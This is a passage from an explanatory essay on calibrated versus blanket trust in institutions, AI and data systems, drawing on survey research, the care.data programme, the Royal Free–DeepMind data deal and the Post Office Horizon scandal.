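Amira also deals with a bank, a hospital and an energy company, each with its own systems and regulators. Working out how far to trust each one would leave her little time for anything else.

*Trust, trustworthiness, and relationships* (O'Doherty, 2022) describes the political theorist Mark Warren's case for sharing this work. Governments make more decisions than any citizen can follow, so people can concentrate on one or two issues and trust others with the rest. For example, a retired nurse might monitor hospital policy closely and trust a housing charity to monitor tenant scoring.

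Even experts depend on this arrangement. Paaßen and colleagues cite the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that we can doubt anything, but not everything at once. An auditor who doubts the scoring software has to trust her own statistical tools, and a doctor who doubts an AI diagnosis has to trust her own experience. Trust can therefore be calibrated even when we defer to someone else, as long as we trust that person the right amount on that question.

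Status alone is a poor guide to who deserves trust. O'Doherty notes that Bernard Madoff, the fraudster, had been chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange. But people who aren't experts can often learn something useful by looking at what each source stands to gain. Suppose the software company says its scores are fair and the housing charity says they discriminate. Amira may not understand the statistics, but she can see that the company profits from selling the software and that the charity raises money by campaigning. If a university team with no stake in the dispute has studied the company's records and agrees with the charity, she has good reason to lean towards the charity.

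Such judgements can still be wrong, partly because expert findings often reach the public through other people. Duenas-Cid and Calzati warn that each person who translates science into everyday language may distort it. For example, a study that finds slightly more rejections of migrants in two cities could lead to a headline about software that bans migrants.

Institutions can take on more of the work of ensuring that trust in them is well founded. O'Doherty gives the example of biobanks, which store people's DNA for research. Much research examines what leads people to trust biobanks. O'Doherty would instead start by asking how a biobank protects its samples from theft, how it vets researchers and who oversees the ethics of their studies. Few donors could check the answers, but independent experts could. O'Doherty admits that a biobank could do all this well and still fail to win the public's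 trust.

It is too much to ask people to calibrate their trust in every system. It is more realistic to ask them to roughly judge a few institutions, with help from others who know more. Their deference to these experts becomes blanket trust if nothing the experts did could reduce it.

### Trusting health authorities after Covid-19

During the Covid-19 pandemic, people had to act on expert advice while the experts were still learning. On 14 March 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told healthy people on its website that they did not need a face mask unless they were caring for someone sick, and that masks might be in short supply. Three weeks later, it told people to cover their mouth and nose around others. By August 2022, it was recommending close-fitting respirators, which it said gave more protection than ordinary masks.

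Someone with blanket trust in the CDC would have believed its first advice as firmly as its last. Someone who decided in April 2020 never to believe the agency again would have missed good advice later. A person with calibrated trust would have relied less on early statements about a new virus than on later ones backed by more evidence, and would have judged the advice on vaccines by the evidence from vaccine trials rather than by what the agency had said about masks.

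The CDC could have made this easier. When it first gave advice on masks, it mixed up whether they protect people with who needed them most, and it did not say how likely the advice was to change. Two health agencies might each make ten statements and get seven right. If one always sounds certain and the other says each time that it is 70% sure, the first has a Brier score of 0.30 and the second a better score of 0.21. The second agency has also warned the public that some of its advice will change.

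However, people may ignore advice that sounds unsure, and in a pandemic this can lead to deaths. Hedged answers from AI made people more sceptical of right and wrong answers alike, and hedged health advice might do the same. But if an agency exaggerates its certainty to get people to comply, they may not believe it next time. Since health agencies must give advice repeatedly, admitting uncertainty seems the better policy, as long as they still say clearly what people should do in the meantime.

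People also need to distinguish scientific claims from political decisions. O'Doherty notes that governments all claimed to follow the science but took very different measures, for example on closing schools. A parent could trust epidemiologists on how the virus spread and still disagree with a minister about whether slowing it was worth months of lost schooling.

Research from the pandemic offers little evidence on whether the public's trust was calibrated. O'Doherty's team reviewed 90 articles on trust and Covid-19 published up to April 2021. Most treated trust as a psychological quantity that researchers could measure by asking people about it. The team singled out only two that considered both people's relationships with institutions and whether the institutions deserved trust.

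### When distrust is the calibrated response

An institution's past conduct is evidence of how it will behave, and some groups have good reason to expect bad treatment. O'Doherty cites work arguing that Black communities in the United States are justified in mistrusting the health care system because of its racism and the harm it has done them. He stresses that this is not an argument against vaccination. A Black patient might be right to expect a hospital to treat her worse than a white patient and still be wrong to think that its vaccines are dangerous. These judgments are hard to separate if she has to rely on the same hospital for information about the vaccines.

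O'Doherty objects to treating such distrust as a fault in the patient. He compares an institution that studies how to raise trust without changing its conduct to an unfaithful husband who researches how to improve his wife's attitude towards him. He describes a better approach, in which pastors, public health officials and mental health workers recorded videos for African-American congregations during the pandemic. The speakers openly acknowledged past harms and existing health inequalities.

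Different people can also be right to trust the same machine to different degrees. Suppose a block of flats has a door camera that recognises 99% of white residents but only 40% of Black residents. If nine in ten residents are white and the rest are Black, it recognises about 93% of residents overall. The landlord may trust it because of that figure, and most tenants will agree from experience. A Black tenant who expects it to fail more often than not is also right. Her distrust is calibrated to how the camera works for her, and persuading her to share the landlord's view would make her trust less accurate.

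Paaßen and colleagues use the term "healthy distrust" for a justified wariness about how people use an AI system. In their example, a health insurer uses an AI system to predict customers' illnesses and set their premiums. Independent agencies have certified the system, but the insurer makes more money if it overestimates the risks. Paaßen and colleagues argue that customers may be justified in distrusting the system even if the insurer does not overcharge them.

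Distrust can be justified here without being calibrated. A customer who knows only about the insurer's incentive may reasonably suspect that her premium is too high. If the premium is accurate, what she knows justifies her suspicion, but the suspicion is wrong, and good evidence from an independent auditor should change her mind. That evidence would not answer the separate objection that insurers should not use predicted illness to set premiums at all.

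Paaßen and colleagues also include unease that people cannot fully explain. They acknowledge that this could delay useful systems, but think that past cases of discrimination, surveillance and data theft justify taking more time. The delay is reasonable if people use it to investigate, since unease can be a good reason to look for a problem. But it is weak evidence that one exists, and a system that helps people should not have to wait until nobody feels uneasy.

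Distrust also does little good if people cannot act on it. Paaßen and colleagues point out that people may have to accept a system they distrust because their job or a welfare application requires it. The Black tenant knows that the camera doesn't work for her, but she still has to get into the building. If the landlord won't replace it, she needs a regulator or a court that can make him.

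## How far does trust explain public acceptance of AI and data systems?

In most surveys, people who trust those behind a technology are also more willing to accept it. Governments and companies often conclude that they must win more trust before the public will accept AI or wider use of people's data. This follows only if trust leads to acceptance, and there is evidence that acceptance can also lead to trust. Many people also use AI without trusting it much.

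### Does trust lead to acceptance or follow from it?

The standard model comes from the Swiss psychologist Michael Siegrist, who published *The Influence of Trust and Perceptions of Risks and Benefits on the Acceptance of Gene Technology* in 2000. Most people cannot judge for themselves whether a genetically modified crop is safe or useful, so they go by what they think of the companies and scientists who work on it. In Siegrist's model, trust raises the benefits people expect and lowers the risks they expect. These two beliefs then determine whether they accept the technology, so trust affects acceptance only indirectly:

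effect of trust on acceptance = (trust → benefit × benefit → acceptance) + (trust → risk × risk → acceptance)

Siegrist tested a model in which trust raises acceptance by increasing perceived benefit and reducing perceived risk, and found that it fitted the survey answers of 1,001 people in Switzerland well. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a hospital wants to use AI to read X-rays, and each extra point of trust in the hospital raises perceived benefit by 0.6 points and lowers perceived risk by 0.4. If each point of benefit adds 0.5 to acceptance and each point of risk subtracts 0.3, an extra point of trust raises acceptance by 0.6 × 0.5 + (−0.4) × (−0.3), or 0.42 points.

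In the rival "associationist" model, which J. Richard Eiser, Susan Miles and Lynn Frewer argued for in *Trust, Perceived Risk, and Attitudes Toward Food Technologies* (2002), people start with a general feeling about the technology. Suppose a doctor missed a tumour in a man's sister and AI spotted it. He likes the idea of AI in hospitals, so he expects large benefits and small risks, and he trusts the company that sells the software, although he knows nothing else about it. A campaign that made him trust the company more would not change his mind about AI, because his trust is a result of his opinion.

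Both models predict that trust, perceived benefit and acceptance will be correlated, so finding that correlation doesn't show which model is right. Comparing similar people is more informative. Siegrist's model predicts that people with more trust will be no more accepting than others who see the same risks and benefits. Under the rival model, trust should be only weakly related to perceived risk among people who accept a technology equally.

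Poortinga and Pidgeon compared the two models in *Trust in Risk Regulation* (2005), using three sets of British data on GM food. They concluded that trust in regulation was an expression of how acceptable people found GM food, not a cause of it. This fits their earlier finding that people with clear views on GM food interpreted news to suit those views.

But GM food was a heated controversy in Britain, and many people had taken sides before anyone asked them about regulators. Trust may matter more when people have no opinion yet. In *Perception of Hazards* (2000), Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found that trust in the authorities was closely linked to the risks and benefits people saw in hazards they knew little about, but not in hazards they knew well. If this also holds for data systems, trust should most affect acceptance of schemes that few people have heard of.

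### Who holds the data, and what for?

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) tested people's reactions to such schemes in its regular survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*. For the fourth wave (2024), researchers questioned 4,947 adults online in July and August 2024 and interviewed by telephone a smaller group who rarely used digital technology.

The online participants saw pairs of imaginary schemes in which one organisation shared personal data with another, and chose the scheme they preferred from each pair. The researchers varied the two organisations, the purpose and the safeguards, then worked out how much each influenced people's choices. Half the participants read that the data was anonymous and half that it could identify people, but this made little difference overall.

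| Feature of the scheme | Influence on choices (anonymous data) |
|---|---|
| Organisation receiving the data | 39% |
| Organisation sharing the data | 34% |
| Safeguard | 15% |
| Purpose | 12% |

Schemes were most popular when they involved NHS services and least popular when they involved big technology companies. The rival model does not easily explain this, because participants had never heard of the schemes and the researchers decided which organisation appeared in each. People could not have come to like the NHS because they already liked the scheme. The result supports Siegrist's view that trust can lead to acceptance, although an organisation's name conveys more than how trustworthy it is. Some participants may have thought that the NHS had a better use for the data.

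The experiment probably understates how much purpose matters. The organisations ranged from the most trusted to some of the least trusted, while the purposes were vague and fairly similar, such as measuring the quality of the receiver's work. A choice between finding a cure for cancer and setting insurance premiums might have influenced people much more. Participants also had to choose one scheme even if they disliked both. In real life people can sometimes refuse, as many patients did by opting out of care.data, an NHS plan to collect GP records.

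The safeguards had surprisingly little effect. Schemes became slightly more popular if the public could decide whether to allow certain uses of the data. But "trusted research environments", which are secure settings where approved researchers can analyse data without taking it away, made schemes with anonymous data slightly less popular. Participants seem to have cared more about who held the data than about how well it was protected. This looks like blanket trust in some organisations and blanket distrust of others. But a safeguard depends on the organisation that applies it, so people who had never heard of a trusted research environment may have sensibly looked at the organisation first.

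Purpose made a clear difference in a newer and much larger survey, DSIT (2026), which covered 30,698 people aged 16 and over between November 2025 and March 2026. When the purpose was to make better decisions and deliver services, 77% were comfortable with businesses using the data they collected, the same share as for government. When the purpose was to uncover patterns and trends, 72% were comfortable with government using data this way, but only 54% with businesses. A company that read only the first result might overestimate how freely its customers would let it use their data.

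People's views of AI also depend on what it is used for. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) found that 59% of people in the UK were concerned about using AI to decide who is eligible for welfare benefits, up from 44% in 2022/23. By contrast, 52% of respondents to DSIT's 2024 survey expected AI to have a positive impact on healthcare. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but someone could easily hold both views, and a general question about whether they accept AI would be a poor way to identify them.

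### The same government, from 31% to 77%

The level of trust a survey finds can depend as much on the wording of the question as on the organisation it asks about. The table shows answers to seven questions about government in Britain or the UK. The first comes from a survey on official statistics that Rodgers (2026) reviews in *Trust and official statistics*, written for the Office for Statistics Regulation. The other six come from DSIT's two surveys.

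| What people said about government | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They trust it | 2023 | 31% |
| They trust it to act in their best interest | 2024 | 38% |
| They trust it to be open about what it does with data | 2024 | 41% |
| They trust it to keep their data safe | 2024 | 48% |
| They trust its departments to keep personal data safe | 2025/26 | 60% |
| They are comfortable with it using data to find patterns | 2025/26 | 72% |
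| They are comfortable with it using data to make better decisions | 2025/26 | 77% |

Differences in dates and samples explain some of the variation. But the three figures for 2024 come from one survey, and more people trusted the government to keep their data safe than trusted it to act in their best interest. By contrast, more people trusted the NHS to act in their best interest (85%) than trusted it to use data effectively to improve services (73%). The table therefore contains figures that could be used to argue either that the public trusts the government with data or that it does not.

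People's general opinion of the government may also affect their answers to more specific questions. DSIT's 2024 survey began eleven days after a general election had brought in a new government. Since August 2023, the share of people who trusted the government to act in their best interest had risen from 31% to 38%, and trust in how it handled data had risen by between four and six points on all five questions. But the new ministers had hardly had time to change how departments stored people's records. Some of the rise may have happened before the election, but the answers most likely rose together because people felt better about the government in general, which is consistent with the rival model of trust.

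Even so, people can tell one part of the state from another. In the 2023 survey that Rodgers describes, 87% said they trusted the Office for National Statistics (ONS), a government department with no minister in charge. The most common reasons were that it had no vested interest (63%) and had the necessary expertise (56%). Independence was also the main reason people trusted the Health and Safety Executive twenty years earlier.

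The figure of 87% leaves out everyone who gave no answer. If 30 of 100 respondents had no opinion of the ONS, 87% of the other 70 would be about 61 people. The survey also had a household response rate of about 21%, and people who trust official statistics may be more willing to fill in an official questionnaire.

Among people who used official statistics, 98% trusted the ONS, compared with 80% of those who did not. Rodgers suggests that use and familiarity may increase trust. But people who trust the ONS may be more likely to look up its figures, so this comparison has the same problem as the research on GM food.

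The choice of answers also affects survey results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys of American attitudes to AI. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option. Without that option, many of them would have had to take a side. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, but the size of the majority depends partly on the questionnaire. Concern is also different from distrust, since someone can worry about losing their job to AI because they trust it to do the job well.

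### How well does trust predict the use and acceptance of AI?

Two recent studies measured how closely attitudes to AI were linked to using or accepting it. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 934 people in December 2025 about generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Its trust score combined their ratings of ten statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

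People with higher trust scores used AI more often and for more purposes. But after the researchers allowed for age, education and other background factors, trust explained only about 9% of the variation in how often people used AI and 3% of the variation in how many things they used it for. Trust was much more closely linked to how well people thought they understood AI. The survey took place at one time, so it cannot show whether trust led people to use AI or using AI led them to trust it.

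The score is also hard to interpret. It averages three parts: how capable people think AI is, how caring and socially skilled they think it is, and how much explanations and sources would increase their trust. Someone who distrusts AI now could still strongly agree with a statement in the third part, "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could explain their outputs."

Suppose Wei thinks AI is unreliable and cold, and scores 2 on each of the first two parts. He would trust it much more if it gave its sources, so he scores 5 on the third. Lin likes AI and scores 4 on each of the first two parts, but has no interest in explanations and scores 1 on the third. Both have an overall trust score of 3. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the third part may work differently because of its wording. When they analysed the three parts together, people with higher scores on the third tended to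 use AI less often and for fewer purposes. Adding it to the other two may therefore have made trust seem to matter less for use than it does.

The participants were also not typical of the Chinese public. They came from an online panel, their average age was 29, two-thirds had at least a bachelor's degree, and all had heard of generative AI.

The second study, *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 488 people in Germany in June 2025. Participants read a story about a tenant and a landlord who each get legal advice from AI. When the two cannot agree, they go to court, where another AI system mediates without a human judge. Participants then rated whether the benefits of AI advice and AI mediation outweighed the risks. Both uses averaged about 3.3 out of 5, which is slightly favourable.

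The best predictor of these ratings was whether people thought AI's recommendations were trustworthy, fair and unbiased. Trust in the German legal system made no clear difference. This does not fit well with the idea that people will accept AI if they trust the institutions around it. However, a court differs from a regulator that inspects AI, and the participants may not have expected judges to supervise the software.

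Even views of AI were only modestly linked to people's ratings. Together with age, education, politics and several other factors, they explained only about 11% of the differences in those ratings. It is also unclear which influences which, because people who like the idea of cheap legal advice may describe AI as fair for that reason.

DSIT's 2024 survey provides further evidence against a simple link between trust and acceptance. People who rarely used digital technology trusted every organisation less than the online participants did. For example, only 6% of them trusted social media companies, compared with 33% of online participants. On Siegrist's model, they should also have seen less benefit in the use of data, but 56% of them agreed that collecting and analysing data was good for society, compared with 44% of online participants. The comparison is rough because they were a small group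 who answered by telephone. Still, people can evidently believe in the value of data while doubting the organisations that hold it.

### Why do people use what they do not trust?

In a 2023 paper in *PLOS ONE*, Sarah Kreps, Julie George, Paul Lushenko and Adi Rao described an AI "trust paradox" in which people's willingness to use AI was greater than their trust in it. In a survey experiment in the United States, they varied the features of AI systems for armed drones, surgery, police surveillance, self-driving cars and social media moderation. The gap was especially clear for police surveillance, which also had more support than the other uses.

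A second experiment explored the reasons. Some people feared missing out, while others expected later versions to be more trustworthy. They also thought that the benefits outweighed the risks and that AI would make things more efficient.

Participants would never operate most of these systems themselves. Supporting police surveillance as a member of the public is different from deciding to use a chatbot. It is also unclear what it means for willingness to "exceed" trust, since the two have no common unit. A person who rates their trust at 4 out of 7 and their support at 5 has not necessarily contradicted themselves.

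Newer surveys help avoid this problem because they measure both how many people use AI and how many have doubts about it. If 59 of every 100 adults use AI and 74 of every 100 worry that it is inaccurate, at least 33 must do both, because 59 + 74 is 33 more than 100. The table applies this calculation to DSIT's 2026 figures and to *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne conducted it with the accounting firm KPMG in late 2024 and early 2025.

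| What people do or accept | Their doubts | Smallest share with both |
|---|---|---|
| Used generative AI in the last three months (UK): 59% | Concerned that AI's information may be inaccurate: 74% | 33% |
| Used a government digital service in the last year (UK): 78% | Did not say they trusted departments to keep data safe: 40% | 18% |
| Comfortable with government using data for better decisions (UK): 77% | Did not say they trusted departments to keep data safe: 40% | 17% |
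| Use AI regularly (47 countries): 66% | Did not say they were willing to trust AI: 54% | 20% |

These are minimum figures, and the real overlaps are probably larger. So people commonly use things they don't fully trust. With government services, this is often because they have no alternative. The most popular services concerned driving and transport, and a driver who doubts the licensing agency's security cannot renew her licence elsewhere.

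People do have a choice about most uses of generative AI, and there the stakes matter. Using it is worthwhile if:

chance that it is right > loss if wrong / (gain if right + loss if wrong)

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to draft a wedding speech. A good draft saves him 30 minutes, and a bad one wastes the two minutes he spends reading it. He should try it if the chance of a good draft is above 2/32, or about 6%, so he could sensibly use the chatbot for this while having very little trust in it. Later he asks whether he can ignore a letter from his landlord. A right answer again saves him 30 minutes, but if he acts on a wrong one, he will spend 100 hours finding a new flat and moving. The chance of a right answer has to be above 6,000/6,030, or about 99.5%, for him to rely on it.

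People's habits seem to follow this pattern. According to DSIT's 2026 survey, 58% of those who used generative AI had used it to write or edit documents, and only 16% for help with legal or financial issues. This may be partly because people write documents more often than they need legal help. But Lai and colleagues found similar reasoning in interviews with 68 students and teachers at a Chinese high school. One person worried little about facts in AI-written stories but was much more sceptical of AI-written news. Another used AI's drafts for unimportant work and checked specialised answers against academic sources, which reduced the need to trust them.

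People also avoid AI for reasons other than distrust. In DSIT's 2026 survey, the most common reason for not using generative AI was a preference for doing things without it (44%). Worries about privacy or security came next (33%), and 31% worried that it might be inaccurate. Someone who enjoys writing her own letters would not start using a chatbot just because it had become more reliable.

### What does "Do you trust AI?" leave out?

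Pollsters often ask about trust in one general question. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), for example, covers the people who run major AI companies. The answers can show whether opinion is favourable and how it changes over time, but like other trust scores, they cannot show on their own whether anyone's trust is calibrated.

Imagine two towns of 100 people. In each, 50 people use a chatbot only to translate menus, which it does well, and the other 50 use it only to work out doses of medicine, which it does badly. In the first town, only the people translating menus trust the chatbot, so all 100 people are right. In the second, only the people working out doses trust it, so all 100 are wrong. If everyone were asked "Do you trust AI?", 50% would say yes in both towns.

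Many people have more detailed views than a general question lets them express. After the German participants had rated the risks and benefits of legal AI, Kieslich and colleagues asked them to explain their ratings in their own words. The question did not mention trust, but many participants discussed how much trust AI deserved, a theme the researchers named "trust calibration". One wrote of AI, "I would never rely on it in a legal dispute." Another warned against blind reliance but thought AI could point out things the two sides had overlooked. Others would use it to learn the basics before seeing a lawyer, or to settle a simple rental dispute out of court.

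The participants had earlier rated the statement that AI's recommendations are trustworthy, so these answers were not entirely spontaneous. The researchers also did not count how many people gave each kind of answer. But the answers show that at least some members of the public can distinguish between tasks without training in how AI works.

Making such distinctions is not enough for trust to be calibrated. A person who would use AI for a simple rental dispute has trust with high specificity, but that trust is misplaced if AI is bad at rental law. Kieslich and colleagues recorded what people thought of legal AI but did not test any legal AI systems, so the study cannot show which participants were right.

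Surveys that ask about separate tasks or uses at least make it possible to find out whether people place more trust in the systems that deserve it more. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* describes one such survey. In May 2026, researchers asked 1,279 people in the UK about different uses of health data, and separately about their confidence in its security. An independent auditor could compare the answers about security with each organisation's record of leaks and with the results of attempts to break into its systems. If people were more confident in organisations with better security, their trust would have good resolution.

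For AI, researchers could ask people how often they expect a chatbot to be right about rental law, then have lawyers mark its answers to 200 questions on the subject. If people expected it to be right 80% of the time and it was right 60% of the time, the survey would show overtrust of 20 percentage points on a subject where a tenant could lose a home by believing a wrong answer. The same people might expect 60% accuracy for translating a menu, where the chatbot is right 95% of the time. Averaged over the two tasks, expected accuracy would be 70% and actual accuracy 77.5%, so combining them would show mild undertrust and hide the danger to the tenant.

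## What happens when trust is assumed or given without grounds?

An organisation that most people trust may start to treat that trust as permission. Two English health projects made this mistake. NHS England assumed that patients would let it collect their GP records under a programme called care.data, and the Royal Free hospital trust in London passed records to the AI company DeepMind without telling the patients. In the Post Office Horizon scandal, institutions gave a computer system blanket trust, and courts convicted hundreds of innocent people. OpenSAFELY, a system for research on health records, instead let outsiders see what researchers did with the data.

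### care.data

The Health and Social Care Act 2012 set up a public body with the power to collect patients' records from GP practices in England. Under care.data, it would collect them every month, and practices had to hand over each patient's records unless that patient opted out. *The social licence for research* (Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods, 2015) lists the programme's six aims. Most concerned better care and more openness, but the last was to drive economic growth by attracting health research to England.

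The programme relied on the assumption that most patients would be happy to share their data for these aims. Carter and colleagues doubt that this assumption had much basis. Earlier studies had found patients willing to help with research, but many of those patients were already interested in a particular condition and had agreed to a single project. A woman who joins an asthma study, for example, knows what the researchers want to find out, but she has not agreed to have her GP record copied every month for questions that nobody has thought of yet. NHS England treated this highly specific trust as blanket trust.

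NHS England announced the plan in a leaflet called "Better Information Means Better Care". According to *Liminality and the Limits of Law in Health Research Regulation*, it went to 26.5 million households but was not addressed to named patients, so it could easily pass for junk mail. The name "care.data" appeared only in a pointer to a website. The leaflet explained the benefits of sharing information but not the risks, although the body collecting the data had acknowledged a small risk that someone could identify patients with rare diseases. It also did not make clear who would see the data or on what terms.

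Patients could refuse, but the leaflet contained no opt-out form. They had to raise this with their GP, who had no extra time or money for such conversations. According to *The social licence for data-intensive health research*, critics argued that the programme disregarded patients' objections.

Under an opt-out scheme, silence counts as agreement. If 100 people receive a leaflet about the scheme, 60 might throw it away unread, 25 might read it and be content, 10 might want to refuse but never get round to asking their GP, and 5 might opt out. The scheme would have 95% participation, though only 25 people had knowingly accepted it.

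Within weeks of the campaign's start, patients and doctors objected so strongly that NHS England suspended the programme in February 2014. The suspension was meant to last six months, but in July 2016 NHS England closed care.data for good.

Carter and colleagues explain the failure with the idea of a "social licence", which is society's tolerance of an activity beyond what the law requires. The term is common in discussions of mining, where a company can obey every regulation and still face protests and costly delays if local people think it behaves badly. Care.data was lawful, but in their view it lacked a social licence for three reasons:

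- It gave people poor grounds for trust, as the leaflet illustrates.
- It changed what patients expected of their GP, who had always kept their secrets and now had to pass them on.
- It left people unsure whether the programme served the public good or commercial interests.

This is an interpretation based on documents and earlier research. Carter and colleagues did not survey the people who objected, so they cannot tell which reason mattered most.

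They also observe that people who agree to take part in research rarely study the information sheet closely, and instead go by a general impression that the project is legitimate and will protect them. A more attractive leaflet, addressed to each patient by name, might therefore have saved care.data without making anyone's records safer.

care.data stopped before it had much of a record, so it is hard to judge whether patients trusted it too little. Those who opted out had no proof that their data would be unsafe, but they also had little evidence that it would be safe, and they could have lost their privacy for good by wrongly trusting the programme. Waiting was a reasonable choice for each of them, although it held up research that might have helped other patients.

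### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In July 2015, clinicians at the Royal Free approached DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, about developing software with patients' data. According to *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017), the two sides signed an agreement in September, and the transfer of records began on 18 November. DeepMind announced the project to the public three months later, on 24 February 2016.

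The announcement described an app called Streams that would alert clinicians to acute kidney injury, which is linked to 40,000 deaths a year in the UK, but the agreement allowed much more than this.

| | What DeepMind told the public | What the agreement provided |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | An app for acute kidney injury | Tools for diagnosis and treatment decisions across many illnesses and organs |
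| Records | Nothing about their number or kind | Identifiable records of every admission, discharge and transfer over more than five years |
| Use of AI | None for the moment | No restriction |
| Links to Google | The data would never be linked to Google accounts | No terms on keeping it apart from Google's other data |

British hospitals normally need a patient's explicit consent to share identifiable records with anyone who isn't directly caring for that patient. DeepMind and the Royal Free argued that the app meant DeepMind was directly caring for everyone in the data. Powles and Hodson found this hard to believe. The Royal Free said that acute kidney injury affected more than one in six in-patients, so as many as five-sixths of patients might never have needed the app. The data included records of people who had come in to have a broken bone set, people who had never had the relevant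 blood test and people who had since died.

Patients had no chance to object, because nobody told them. A *New Scientist* investigation revealed the details on 29 April 2016. Hal Hodson reported that the data would include information about HIV, drug overdoses and abortions, according to *Private by default*, a 2025 legal article. In June, a freedom of information request brought out another document, which set out plans for a much broader partnership.

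Hodson had helped expose the deal, so the paper he wrote with Powles is not a detached account. However, its main evidence is the wording of the agreement, which does not depend on his opinion.

Powles and Hodson saw no reason to doubt that DeepMind meant its promise about Google accounts, but they found little or nothing in the contracts to back it up. A patient who believed the promise would have been relying on DeepMind's current managers to stay in charge and never change their minds. A contract term with a penalty for breaking it and an auditor to check compliance would have given her much better grounds for trust.

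In July 2017, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, found that the Royal Free had broken data protection law in how it shared the records. The regulator required the hospital trust to change its practice but did not fine it. *Private by default* reports that in 2023 the High Court struck out a claim against Google on behalf of 1.6 million patients, because they had no realistic prospect of showing that they had a reasonable expectation of privacy.

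So the regulator's finding brought the patients no money. The court's decision didn't mean the hospital had acted properly, though someone who heard only about the court case could easily conclude that it had.

The Royal Free's patients may have been right to trust it to treat their kidneys, but the hospital was wrong to act as though that trust also covered giving their records to a technology company. Surveys that find very high trust in the NHS could encourage other hospitals to make the same mistake.

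### The Post Office and Horizon

From 1999, Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, showed money missing from many local branches when it was not. Between then and 2015, courts wrongly convicted hundreds of the subpostmasters who ran these branches. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes how some victims went to prison and others went bankrupt, became homeless or saw their families break up. At least seven people killed themselves.

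Hyde writes that the computer evidence was "known to be flawed". Anyone at the Post Office who knew about the faults was asking the courts to trust Horizon more than they did, rather than overtrusting it themselves.

The law made this easier. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone using a computer's output as evidence in a criminal case in England and Wales to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended scrapping the rule. Since the rule ended, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. In the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), ministers summed this up as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

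In theory, a defendant can overturn the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution then has to prove that it was working. But subpostmasters saw only the figures on their screens. The Post Office and Fujitsu, the company that made Horizon, held the records of faults, so subpostmasters had to produce evidence that they were the least able to get.

The presumption can also cause serious errors when a system is right nearly all the time. In an imaginary network of 10,000 branches, staff steal money at 20 branches in one year, and the software reports a shortfall at all 20. It also reports a false shortfall at 100 honest branches. It is therefore right about 9,900 branches, or 99%, and an official could correctly call it very reliable. But 100 of the 120 reported shortfalls are false, so a court that presumes the computer is right will convict five innocent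 people for every thief.

These convictions would seem to confirm that the software worked. If all 120 defendants lost their cases, the network would have records of 120 reported shortfalls and 120 proven thefts. The charity with the AI translator had the same problem on a smaller scale, because it counted every unnoticed mistake as a success.

The justice minister Sarah Sackman seemed to have this kind of trust in mind when she launched a review of the presumption in January 2025. Computer Weekly quoted her warning against "a blanket 'no questions asked' acceptance of the accuracy of digital evidence".

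Reform is difficult because computer evidence is now used in so many cases, including large numbers of driving offences. If Parliament simply brought back section 69, it might apply to every text message and email. The government therefore proposed that any change should cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not evidence that a device merely records, such as photographs.

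In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a more selective rule in the House of Lords, according to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). It would abolish the presumption and admit computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. A driver who accepted a speed camera's reading would not hold up the court, while a subpostmaster who disputed a shortfall could make the prosecution show that the software worked. This comes close to calibrated trust, because courts would spend their effort on the evidence most likely to be wrong.

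Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the Lords about a letter from the minister on the law in other countries. Courts in France require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered. In Germany, systems must pass formal tests before courts can rely on their output, and India requires strict authentication. He pointed out that criminal justice still functioned in these countries.

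But Chakrabarti withdrew the proposal. Arbuthnot had the impression that the minister wanted to deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure instead. He was willing to give her the benefit of the doubt, though he said that changing those rules would leave the presumption in place. According to Hansard, Lord Keen, for the opposition, complained in the same debate that the government had already had long enough. The *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the procedure rules, lists possible rules to encourage people to comply with the existing conditions for admitting computer evidence. That would be a smaller change than the one Chakrabarti proposed.

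Hansard also records Baroness Kidron asking how someone could challenge a computer's evidence without proper access to the computer. New rules would have to address this too, because a right to dispute Horizon's figures would be of little use to a subpostmaster who could not obtain the fault records.

Putting the damage right has been slow. Hyde describes a long, adversarial claims process in which legal costs and payments to litigation funders took a large part of some settlements. In June 2026, a committee of MPs urged ministers to clear the remaining claims in one compensation scheme by the end of the year and called for an immediate interim payment from Fujitsu, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. The same month, Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* (2026) reported the referral of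 a lawyer who had led the Post Office's court case against subpostmasters.

A similar dispute has begun over Capture, the software some branches used before Horizon. Lord Beamish told the Lords that the first Capture case was going to the Court of Appeal and that the Post Office was opposing it. The convicted woman has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result. Beamish thought the Post Office was still arguing that the computer could not be wrong.

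### OpenSAFELY

Researchers urgently needed health records when Covid-19 reached Britain in 2020. A team led from the University of Oxford and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine built OpenSAFELY, which lets researchers study the GP records of tens of millions of people without seeing or copying them.

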